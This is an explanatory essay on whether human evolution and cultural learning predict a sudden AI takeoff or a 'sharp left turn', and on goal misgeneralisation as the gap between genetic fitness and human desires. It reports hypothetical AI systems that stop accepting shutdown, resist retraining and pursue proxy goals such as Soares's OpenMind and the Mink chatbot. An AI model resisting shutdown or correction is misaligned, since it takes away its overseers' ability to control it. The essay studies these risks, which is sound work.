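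The formula gives a steep but smooth curve, in which halving the error rate always doubles how long a skill lasts. A sharper change requires the further assumption that people who know more also invent more. Suppose each generation invents new skills equal to 7 per cent of those it already has. At 90 per cent accuracy it loses 10 per cent, so its stock of skills shrinks by 3 per cent a generation. At 95 per cent accuracy it loses only 5 per cent, so the stock grows by 2 per cent a generation without limit. A small gain in accuracy thus turns decline into growth, although growth of 2 per cent would still look modest for a long time.

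A commenter on Ngo's post objected that some things, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house. So the number of teachable skills could rise gradually even if each skill became teachable abruptly. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive. He thought accuracy would matter more where some skills are prerequisites for others.

Ngo also mentions Robin Dunbar's work on human evolution, which suggests that brains grew because human ancestors had to cope with larger social groups. Culture may be much more valuable in a larger group, so growth in group size could also have made its value rise quickly.

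The case for Christiano's explanation is that culture requires at least two individuals. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, the speaker may lie, and a listener who receives honest and useful information may never return the favour. Selection on individuals could therefore fail to favour cultural skills that would benefit everyone. But Ngo points out that many altruistic behaviours evolved despite the same obstacles, often by starting among relatives, and that Laland thinks language began among relatives too. If chimpanzees evolved altruism, it is hard to see why they would not also have evolved something even more useful. Ngo still considers Christiano's explanation the most likely, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

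The remaining possibility, that cultural skills are very complex, is the hardest to judge. Human infants learn language very easily, and if that ability depends on earlier selection for general cognitive skills, chimpanzees might have found it very hard to acquire.

Ngo would also like to see other cases in which evolution missed an important leap for a long time. He suggests the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared in a short period. A few such cases would make it more plausible that selection often overlooks large gains, which is what Christiano's argument requires.

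### Whether developers will miss things too

Even if natural selection overlooked something simple, Christiano's conclusion depends on developers not doing the same. Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. The field of AI dismissed neural networks for many years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* highlighted the limits of simple ones. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it could bring chimpanzees huge gains in fitness. Developers have the human example to copy, but they understand little about how human intelligence works.

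Ngo expects Christiano to answer that overlooked ideas have rarely caused sudden jumps in other technologies, a claim that can be tested against the historical record. But he thinks AI differs from most technologies because people choose only a general method and leave the detailed design to gradient descent. Their intuitions about what might work are therefore only loosely connected to what makes a network function, so they could easily miss something important.

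It also means that progress depends on computing power (compute) as well as ideas. Ngo asks whether the two are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, an insight matters less when compute is plentiful, and steady growth in compute smooths out the effect of irregular discoveries. If they are complements, an insight matters more when compute is plentiful, so a late discovery causes a larger jump.

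Suppose compute starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. In the substitutes case, performance equals compute, and an insight adds 100 points. In the complements case, performance is the square root of compute until an insight lets developers use compute fully, and then it equals compute. The table gives the size of each jump in years of progress at the rate before the insight.

| Insight found in | Substitutes | Complements |
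|---|---|---|
| Year 4 (compute 16) | 16 → 116, nearly 3 years | 4 → 16, 4 years |
| Year 10 (compute 1,024) | 1,024 → 1,124, about 7 weeks | 32 → 1,024, 10 years |

The delay matters in this way only if the insight's benefit grows with compute. An insight that always multiplied performance by ten would be worth the same number of years whenever someone found it.

Ngo guesses that compute and insight used to be substitutes, because researchers built a lot of knowledge about each task into their programs. Many researchers have since accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more compute eventually work best. They now look for insights that make better use of compute, which suggests that the two have become complements. Ngo says he is very uncertain about this.

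Developers might also know what they want but fail to train for it, which Ngo calls "capabilities misspecification". They may find it hard to provide good feedback or build the right training environment. They might instead train on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, as he thinks they did with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The abilities they cared about would then be side effects of training, much as science was a side effect of human evolution, and could improve abruptly for the same reason. The post by tristanm similarly objects that researchers have mostly optimised narrow stand-ins for intelligence and may never have a true measure of it.

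Christiano replies that this may be true of one training run but not of the whole field, because developers can notice that a system is not useful and change how they train the next one. Ngo finds that plausible for the past, but expects misspecification to get worse as systems generalise in ways nobody understands well. He also concedes that people can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so a system with large gaps can still be useful, whereas an animal in the wild has to manage everything itself. This should make the economic value of AI rise more smoothly than the reproductive success of a species.

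### The answers to Ngo

One commenter took Christiano's argument to be about what evolution was selecting for, and thought Ngo had misread it as a claim that evolution is a poor optimiser. On this reading, developers as clumsy as natural selection would still make continuous progress in usefulness if they kept selecting for it. The commenter compared evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because of the mathematics he already knows. His ability at algebra jumps, but nobody would say he had overlooked algebra until then, because he was trying to learn physics. The commenter also asked Ngo whether a monkey born with a little more culture would really have more offspring.

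Ngo answered that culture eventually increases fitness a great deal, so one could equally well say that selection optimises fitness badly. He wanted to know whether evolution took an odd path to culture, or whether any path would have involved a sudden gain in usefulness. The physicist example doesn't settle this. It shows how a late change of target can produce a jump, but the physicist also learned algebra quickly because he already had the prerequisites, and Ngo suspects that prerequisites explain the jump in culture too.

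Another commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo gave even odds that simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers would pursue every simple and powerful change. If Christiano needs both to be true, and they are independent, his argument has a 15 per cent chance of holding. But Ngo said the two questions are closely linked, so multiplying the numbers is unreliable. The commenters also disagreed about which side the chimpanzee example supports. If simple changes would have worked, that supports Christiano's account of the past, but it also shows that simple changes can have enormous effects, and developers might stumble on one. Ngo replied that his reasoning had several layers, and that at each one he became less confident that he was still asking the right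 question.

### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

Yudkowsky's main reply is that natural selection did not favour advanced technology in humans either. It favoured people who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain could later handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear plant. People developed new ways of thinking in the meantime, but these didn't require new brains. He therefore thinks chimpanzees are poor at technology because their minds are not general enough, rather than because selection didn't favour technology.

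Yudkowsky infers from the modest genetic changes since the split from chimpanzees that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind can give it abilities in many fields at once. He writes, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." If such additions exist, developers might find one regardless of what evolution was selecting for. This is a good reply to the claim that the human example shows nothing, because the example shows that at least one such path exists. It doesn't show that developers are on a similar path, or that they would reach the crucial addition late.

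He expects AI's progress towards generality to look at least somewhat different from evolution's, because developers do aim at it. He also finds it very plausible that AI will first become general with simpler machinery than a chimpanzee's brain, and so be weaker than a human at that point. But he denies that the world would then have years to adjust, because developers could put a hundred times more compute into the system, and it might already write code and do exact arithmetic, which no early human could do.

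Yudkowsky also calls Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano finds a difference between evolution and AI development, dismisses the human case because of it, and then assumes smooth progress without working out what curve the difference should produce. The criticism is fair as far as evolution is concerned, because explaining the human jump another way removes a reason to expect jumps but gives no reason to expect smoothness. Christiano has a separate argument for smoothness. He says somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the slightly worse version would already transform the world. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the relevant machinery in human brains but less than 10 per cent of the impact on the world.

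When the two discussed this, Christiano used evolution as a precedent for his own view. He expects AI to overtake human researchers at improving AI when it becomes roughly as fast as they are, just as cultural evolution overtook genetic evolution when it became as fast. He sees no reason why AI should go from contributing little to doubling its abilities in seconds. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as natural selection, and doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI either. Christiano suggested tracking how much compute a given task requires as methods improve, or how the quality of results changes at fixed spending. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that anyone would learn anything important from compute requirements.

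They came closer to the source of their disagreement when Yudkowsky described an AI system that only starts to work once somebody learns the right trick, such as using batch normalisation to make a network easier to train. Christiano expects this to happen to individual projects all the time, but not to the leading ones, because they have already found the easy gains. He similarly attributed DeepMind's sudden success at the board game Go to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. This matches his account of human evolution, in which a neglected ability improves quickly once natural selection starts to favour it. His forecast of smooth progress therefore assumes that money and attention will reach whatever turns out to matter well before it becomes decisive.

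Yudkowsky rejects that assumption. He thinks important technologies often begin as odd prototypes that few people in a large field are paying attention to, and that very powerful AI could begin this way even if companies are spending trillions on AI in general.

### What each side still has to show

Christiano's argument still depends on two premises that evolutionary history can't establish. The first is that the abilities that made humans powerful would have improved steadily if natural selection had favored them directly. The second is that developers are selecting for the equivalent abilities in AI early enough to keep easy gains from accumulating. Yudkowsky needs to show that current AI development will also reach the kind of small change that made human minds so general, and that it will do so before weaker general systems have had years to change the world.

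Ngo proposed a thought experiment that isolates the first of Christiano's premises. Breeders select monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would reach one much more smoothly than humans did. The commenter who defended Christiano agreed, provided that the breeders could also reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as ours.

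## Cultural learning and the argument for a sharp left turn

Human genes have changed little in ten thousand years, but people can do far more now because of what they have learned and passed on. Some writers on AI safety think a trained AI system will similarly learn much faster than its developers can follow. They also fear that its goals won't keep up with its abilities.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects that some team will eventually train an AI that copes well with problems far outside its training and goes on to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it probably won't need training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering. Soares calls this the sharp left turn, and it is central to his pessimism. He predicts that whatever had kept the AI aligned with its developers' goals will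 fail at the same time.

### Why Soares expects goals to lag behind abilities

Selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but those apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They couldn't aim at genetic fitness because they couldn't reason about it. Humans can reason about it, yet they kept the old desires and use their new abilities to satisfy them, for example by using contraception to have sex without having children. Anyone who had predicted the behaviour of the apes' descendants from how well the apes' own behaviour served their genes would have been badly wrong.

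Soares has a second reason, which doesn't depend on evolution. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure. He pictures this structure as a well that an AI slides into once training pushes it close enough. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, and he sees no similar well that would draw an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. An AI that reasons well will also see that it can't achieve much after it has been shut down, so its reasoning will work against any habit of accepting shutdown that it learned in training.

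He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulations, teach them to let certain characters remove them from a game, and find that the systems answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system begins to generalise widely. In new situations, it keeps the reasoning ability it gained from training but no longer accepts shutdown.

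Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance because he expects AI systems to score increasingly well on measures of alignment before the turn, so good scores don't reassure him. He admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't name those thresholds. His case therefore relies more on the human precedent than it would if experiments on present systems could settle the matter.

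The turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Humans can't rewire their own brains, and they still left other animals far behind.

One commenter on the post accepted that scientific reasoning and the steady pursuit of goals might have the same underlying structure, but asked why an AI should acquire both at about the same time. The commenter pointed out that matter and energy are also equivalent, yet learning to harness huge amounts of energy hasn't let anyone create huge amounts of matter. Likewise, even with the shared structure that Soares describes, an AI might become superhuman at science long before it had coherent goals to defend.

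### What dies with the learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that human progress suddenly sped up, but attributes this to something peculiar to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and has to learn the rest again. Humans broke this pattern by teaching one another, so each generation could start from part of what the last one knew.

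Pope estimates how much was being lost. He assumes that a brain makes two small learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. A single brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes one step. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters lasting culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates per evolutionary step. He concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

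This estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody has a good way to compare the two. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster than genes.

On this account, human progress accelerated because knowledge began to build up across generations instead of being lost, not because brains suddenly improved. Brains improved smoothly as they grew or became more efficient, but this made little difference to the pace of progress until knowledge could accumulate.

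Pope sees no comparable loss in AI training. Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the learning accumulates in the model. Laboratories also put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of dividing it among millions of small ones that they then delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computing power used on the old ones, but each leading model uses several times as much as its predecessor. If the factor were ten, all earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent of the computing power used for the latest one, so recovering all of it would help only slightly.

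Researchers have built systems in which one learning process shapes another, as evolution shaped brains. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Pope infers that giving the inner process billions of times as much computing power as the outer one would be a terrible way to build AI, whatever its effect on safety.

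Soares and Pope therefore compare AI with different parts of the human story.

| Human history | Counterpart for Soares | Counterpart for Pope |
|---|---|---|
| The genome, shaped by natural selection | The model's parameters, shaped by training | The model's design and the settings of its training |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the trained AI works out for itself | Training the model's parameters |
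| Culture | None that he relies on | Knowledge that carries over in the parameters and the training data |

On Soares's view, the fast learner hasn't arrived yet, whereas on Pope's it is gradient descent, and developers have had the full benefit of it for years.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could gather new training data, for instance by running biology experiments in quick succession. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly unlock a learning process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. He argues that humans became good at so many things because science kept widening the range of what they could learn from, not because a small change to the brain made them general.

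Pope is also fairly hopeful about alignment. He lists eight alignment methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and eleven recent technical advances in AI. He doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods, except for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new design could disrupt. He suggests that researchers test this forecast by picking a method and an advance at random and trying them together. He considers AI-made training data the riskier route, because a model gets its values mostly from its data and a feedback loop could change those values in strange ways.

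### Whether animals had already solved the problem

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputes the argument's biology in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), pointing out that animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach and offspring imitate. Mothers affect their young through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Such channels evolved repeatedly because they are so useful, which makes it odd that a huge gain of this kind should have gone unused until humans.

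Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. About 10 per cent of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's cortex behave this way. To him this looks like a way for a young animal to copy much of its parents' behaviour. But a neuron that responds to an observed action doesn't necessarily help the animal learn it, so it is far from clear how much a young animal could copy this way.

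Pope replied that these channels were full. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and each generation of some species also teaches its young the same 1,000 units. After *t* generations the species has *t* + 1,000 units. Teaching gives it a permanent 1,000-unit advantage, but it still gains only one unit per generation. If instead each generation keeps everything it inherited and adds 100,000 units of its own, the total after *t* generations is about 100,000*t*. Human culture changed the rate of progress in this way, unlike other animals' teaching.

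The reply explains how animal culture can exist without taking off, but not why it stopped growing. Kulveit doubts that the channels were full, and thinks animals passed on no more because doing so wouldn't have benefited them overall. Something else must then have made it worthwhile for humans. He suggests that ideas began to spread like an infection, with each person who held an idea passing it to more than one new person on average before dying or forgetting it. From then on, culture was a second process of variation and selection running on human brains. This process produced the use of fire, symbolic language and trade much faster than genetic evolution could have.

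He adds a fable to show why the difference matters. In a fantasy world, an ancestor that repeats a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises its fitness by half. Plenty of animals could memorise and pass on 128 bits, but none happens to have the right ones. Progress there would be very sudden and would not depend on a larger capacity for teaching. Language may have been like this. Kulveit compares it to plugging modems into an old telephone line, which lets the same wires carry far more information. If the human breakthrough was a discovery like that, AI systems could conceivably make one too.

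Pope answered that he had never meant to explain why humans in particular broke through. He claims only that a large unused resource was necessary for such a sudden gain, and that AI training has none of similar size. Kulveit thinks this version of the argument is more likely to be true, but that we can infer much less about AI from it, because almost anything could count as an unused resource.

The dates are a further problem for both of them. One commenter on Kulveit's essay notes that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and had only a moderate advantage over other hominids for most of that time. Tools improved gradually, farming began independently in six places from around 12,000 years ago, and writing began about 6,000 years ago. The commenter thinks farming is a better candidate for the turn than the origin of the species. A reader of Pope's essay similarly asked why progress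 jumped again once enough modern humans lived together, and suspected that the cause had to do with human intelligence in general. Pope can reply that knowledge builds up slowly from almost nothing, especially in small groups. But then cultural learning only started a slow acceleration, and some other cause has to explain the timing of that acceleration.

None of this restores Soares's conclusion. Kulveit distrusts strong claims about AI drawn from human evolution, including claims that AI will advance in jumps. He objects to Pope's confidence that we understand the human case well enough to set it aside.

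### The carmaker with landmines for hubcaps

Pope illustrates his view with a story about engineers who want to build very reliable cars. None of their prototypes has ever exploded, but someone warns that better cars might explode because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and fit armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers have almost nothing to learn from this. If they studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes and put armour between the driver and the wheels, they would do nothing about the real danger of a burning fuel tank.

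The landmine in Pope's analogy stands for evolution's odd arrangement. Pope argues that to repeat the human sharp left turn by the same mechanism, developers would have to set up an obvious inner learner whose training objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designs it, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do that.

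The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not persuaded. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he imagines that big corporations really had fitted landmines in their cars and still come to dominate the market with the best cars in the world. He would want to know that, because it would show how far companies can be trusted to notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that evolution isn't a human organisation, so its results aren't evidence of how organisations fail. Pope is right, but his EVO-Inc. story assumes what he needs to prove. Readers accept that EVO-Inc. is irrelevant because they know exactly why its cars exploded, but Kulveit denies that anyone knows as much about human culture.

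Mowshowitz also thinks the conditions on Pope's list are too strict. He argues that an inner learner could be dangerous even if no one created it deliberately, and that it would only have to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not billions of times stronger. Supervision wouldn't help if it were too weak. As an example, he notes that reproduction has always limited which cultures survive, yet many cultures today are very bad at producing children. Pope replied that he meant the list to describe only what it would take to repeat the human turn for the same reasons, not every way a trained system could acquire bad goals.

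Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the AI industry as a whole might meet Pope's conditions. Many companies start training runs, often with objectives that don't mention human values, and some do little safety testing until a run is over. Developers then copy the methods that did best, which acts as a slow outer selection process. Pope answered that no company will suddenly have a hundred thousand or a billion times more computing power than its rivals. Byrnes called this a straw man, because a better algorithm could make one run far more capable without such an increase. Pope agreed that a better algorithm was a more plausible source of a jump, but such a jump would not come from the mechanism that produced the human one.

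### How much an explained precedent can still show

Mowshowitz thinks evolution must be some evidence about how AI will develop. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and if people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would surely seem less likely, so what actually happened should make it seem more likely.

Pope replied that Soares's argument works if the human turn would have been unlikely unless learning systems in general tend to behave that way. Pope thinks the turn was almost certain anyway, given how much learning evolution wasted and how culture preserved it, so the turn can't favour either view. He also considers the world Mowshowitz imagines nearly impossible.

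Both points are sound, and the answer depends on how sure one is of Pope's explanation. As with changing selection pressures, the human case can multiply the odds of a general tendency by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is now the probability that humans would have taken off without such a tendency. Suppose someone gives Pope's explanation a 70 per cent chance of being right and thinks that, if it is wrong, humans had only a 10 per cent chance of taking off without a general tendency. Then *p* is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.73, and the odds rise by a factor of at most about 1.4. With only 30 per cent confidence in Pope's explanation, *p* is 0.37 and the maximum factor is about 2.7. In both cases the human example is still some evidence for a general tendency, but too weak to support a confident forecast.

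Mowshowitz also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how the human turn came about. He thinks the two routes to fast takeoff that Pope allows are very like culture. AI systems that do AI research resemble people working out how to educate other people, and AI systems that seek out training data resemble people preparing lessons for their children. He sees no reason why the speed-up should be small. An AI as good as a human researcher, running faster and in many copies, could accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. Even if AI took over the work in stages, he would expect the change to take a few years at most, compared with centuries for industrial civilisation and millennia for farming.

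He also uses Pope's claim about generality to argue against Pope. If people became general by building on one another's work, then AI systems that build on their own work could become general in the same way. He isn't reassured that alignment methods have kept working through past advances, because Soares predicts that they will fail only at a higher level of ability.

Pope answered that similarity is the wrong thing to measure, because the same fact can have different consequences in different systems. For example, more optimisation leads to more progress. In AI this predicts that the present trend will continue, while in human evolution it predicts a leap, because culture released so much optimisation at once. He also insisted that a sharp left turn requires alignment to break down as well as a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz had called a takeoff within a few years "a sharp enough left turn",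 but that leaves out the breakdown in alignment that Soares also predicted. Mowshowitz does make a good case that AI research done by AI could be very fast, but that case is about AI and doesn't depend on human evolution.

### Models that keep learning

Pope's claim that nothing is lost holds for training, but it is much less true after a company releases a model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its parameters, evaluating it and then deploying it. The deployed model learns nothing lasting from its users, so anything valuable it works out in one conversation is missing from the next. Kulveit made the same complaint about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which no longer knows what a user explained to it once they open another chat.

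Losing what a model learns in use looks much like an animal's knowledge dying with it. Companies can recover some of what is lost by training later models on records of earlier work, but a method that let models keep learning in use would recover much more. It is unclear whether such a method would produce a jump in capabilities like the one humans made through cultural learning.

Byrnes raised a version of this question in 2023, in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody had given them any new information. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could also improve in this way and became superhuman within days, but language models at the time could not. Byrnes therefore suggested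 that takeoff might be fast if somebody got this kind of autonomous learning to work reliably in a general system.

Another commenter saw nothing special about autonomous learning. If it is less efficient than training on existing text, developers will keep using text for as long as they have enough. Progress would jump only if autonomous learning suddenly became much better, as it would with any method. The commenter granted that an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, and had read 10 trillion words or word fragments (about 317,000 years of reading at one a second), would take off extremely fast. But the commenter expected learning to become more efficient gradually.

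Pope's own answer was that a system can teach itself only where it can tell its good work from its bad. It can then produce many attempts, train on the best and repeat. Chess has a perfect test in the result of the game, and computers can check mathematical proofs. Scientific theories and military strategies have no comparable test, so a system's scores would eventually stop tracking real quality and the gains would end. This seriously limits the comparison with AlphaZero. It is less of a limit on an AI that can run experiments, though the AI would have to wait for the results.

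Another commenter thought AI could get a boost from culture without any new way of learning. Once a system understands enough to judge what is worth learning, the knowledge already on the internet should become far more useful to it. The commenter suggested that copies of a 12-year-old, run on a computer for a thousand years with internet access, probably wouldn't produce much, while copies of the same person at 19 might produce a great deal because they could plan their studies and divide up the work. Early humans had no such store of knowledge to draw on, so the effect on AI could be larger than the original effect on people. But nobody has shown that this change happens at a sharp threshold, and people differ a lot in how well they direct their own learning.

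Developers have two main ways to make learning last. They can let a model write notes and read them later, or they can keep updating its parameters.

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that most of the field treats continual learning as managing context, the text a model has in front of it. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps, can save facts, strategies and working code for later. Developers can also train it to take better notes by rewarding it for how well it does on a later task using notes from an earlier one. If many agents share a store of notes, each can use what another learned minutes before. This sharing is recognisably a culture, and it spreads knowledge much faster than teaching a child does.

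Notes may not be enough, however. Byrnes doubts that anyone could learn chemistry from scratch in ten minutes, even with unlimited reading material and any number of clones helping. He thinks deep understanding requires changes to the parameters. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that a model can't pick up the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it, and that this ability would have to come from a program that keeps collecting data and running gradient descent. One reader disagreed about how hard this would be, and leaned towards thinking that occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning would be enough. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the problem may not be as difficult as it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in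 2026.

Continual learning would restore one part of the analogy, because it would preserve knowledge that is now lost. How suddenly AI would improve depends on how continual learning is developed. Natural selection couldn't deliberately address the same kind of loss in animals, and cultural learning took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. AI developers know about the problem and already recover part of what is lost through notes and retraining. If those methods improve a little every few months, the benefit will be spread over years. A jump would require a method that hardly works until somebody discovers a missing component, and then lets thousands of deployed copies pool everything they learn.

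Soares's worry about goals is a separate question. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether models that reason at great length before answering already meet the conditions on his list, with the reasoning as the inner learner. Another reader replied that developers can train on the reasoning itself as well as the result, whereas natural selection can't encode what an animal saw in its genes. The model also keeps what it knew about human values before it began to reason, while every animal has to learn from scratch. Both differences favour Pope, and the second would still hold for a model that learned while in use.

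However, such a model would keep changing after its developers tested it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that today's safety evaluations would fail for this reason. If an agent wrote its notes in plain language, overseers could read them, but changes to its parameters would be much harder to interpret. Developers would therefore have to keep repeating their tests as long as the model kept learning.

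## Human goals and genetic fitness

Soares expects an AI's goals to lag behind its abilities, and his example is the gap between what spread human genes and what humans want. The same gap supports a broader argument, which doesn't depend on a sharp left turn:

1. For millions of years, natural selection favoured traits that spread the genes behind them.
2. It produced creatures that pursue proxies, such as sweet food, sex and status, instead of the spread of their genes.
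3. In the surroundings where these proxies evolved, pursuing them usually did spread genes.
4. In modern surroundings the two come apart. People use contraception, and they sweeten food with sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories.
5. So an outer process can select for one thing and produce an inner learner that pursues another.
6. So training an AI towards a goal need not give it that goal.

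The last step assumes that training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, which many critics deny. Others say the argument's earlier claims about biology are wrong.

### From an illustration to a forecast

In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection gave humans any motive besides genetic fitness. Creatures with only that motive would care for their grandchildren until they themselves became a burden, and then kill themselves. Part of his answer is that such creatures would have to trace long chains of consequences from their actions to their descendants, and brains that can do this are hard to build. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, but a liking for sugar can promote fitness in creatures that don't understand it.

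Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument its technical vocabulary. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most organisms likewise follow habits that selection gave them, whereas humans plan how to reach objectives of their own, and a trained neural network might do the same. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the task of making the network's objective match the training objective, and "outer alignment" for the separate task of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers intend.

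Their own example is an AI that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An AI that seeks doors and one that seeks red things then earn the same score, so the score can't favour either. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an AI that had learned to seek red would navigate as skilfully as before, but to the wrong objects.

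Researchers have since seen this happen. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which an AI was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Putting the coin in random places during training helps, because running to the end then earns a different score from collecting the coin. But developers can do this only if they have thought of the difference between the two goals and the AI doesn't resist retraining. A capable AI might resist for the same reason that many people would refuse an operation to make them care only about their genes.

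In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can exist, but they say they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) put far more weight on the human case. He wrote that humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, although it is a very simple and exact objective, and that this is what happened "in the only case we know about". He added that farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from fitness. The separation came late, when a burst of technology that included contraception broke many of the old connections between the two at once. If AI follows the same course, Soares is right to distrust good scores in training.

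The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout disagrees with the passage about fitness. He argues that dividing alignment into an outer and an inner problem turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. If developers can give an AI good goals without first making it pursue the training objective itself, they don't need to do what evolution failed to do, which was to make people care about genetic fitness.

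Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison central to their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of its stories, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. The first expects them to care only about fitness, and so to eat only nutritious food and have sex only to produce children. The second correctly expects them to value things that used to go along with fitness, and to keep valuing those things after they learn what fitness is.

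The book also argues that nobody could have foreseen the details. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), its examples include the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to delight its users so that they keep paying. They ask what might replace delighted users for Mink, as sucralose replaces sugar for people. Mink might like strings of gibberish more than any real conversation. Training would never have penalized this preference, because no user ever typed such strings. Once it was powerful enough, Mink would fill the world with them.

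### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The conclusion drawn from this example grew much stronger between 2019 and 2025. At first it was that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a learner that pursues it. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it.

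One clear case is enough to establish the weak conclusion. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this use of the comparison with evolution, though the essay rejects nearly every other. A commenter there thinks the weak conclusion barely needs evolution, because a good score in training never shows how a system achieved it. On this view, humans are one example of a general point about optimisation, and experiments like CoinRun are others.

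A single case can't support the strong conclusion that failure is nearly certain, even if evolution is a perfect model of AI training. If someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after one failure in one trial, the probability of failure in the next is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. That would be alarming, but it is well short of near-certainty, and it doesn't measure how bad the failure would be.

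Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap with a different argument, that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. *IABIED Book Review* reports critics' reply that, by similar counting, large neural networks shouldn't be able to generalise at all. The vast majority of functions that fit the training data give wrong answers on other data, yet trained networks regularly give right ones. The rarity of compatible goals is therefore weak evidence that training will miss them, unless training picks among goals more or less at random.

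Hunger, lust, ambition and love of children all helped people to reproduce, so human drives don't look random. An observer who knew how early humans lived could have guessed that they would enjoy energy-rich food, but probably not that their descendants would invent sucralose. The human case therefore suggests that a learner's goals will be related to what it was selected for, but that it may satisfy them in very surprising ways.

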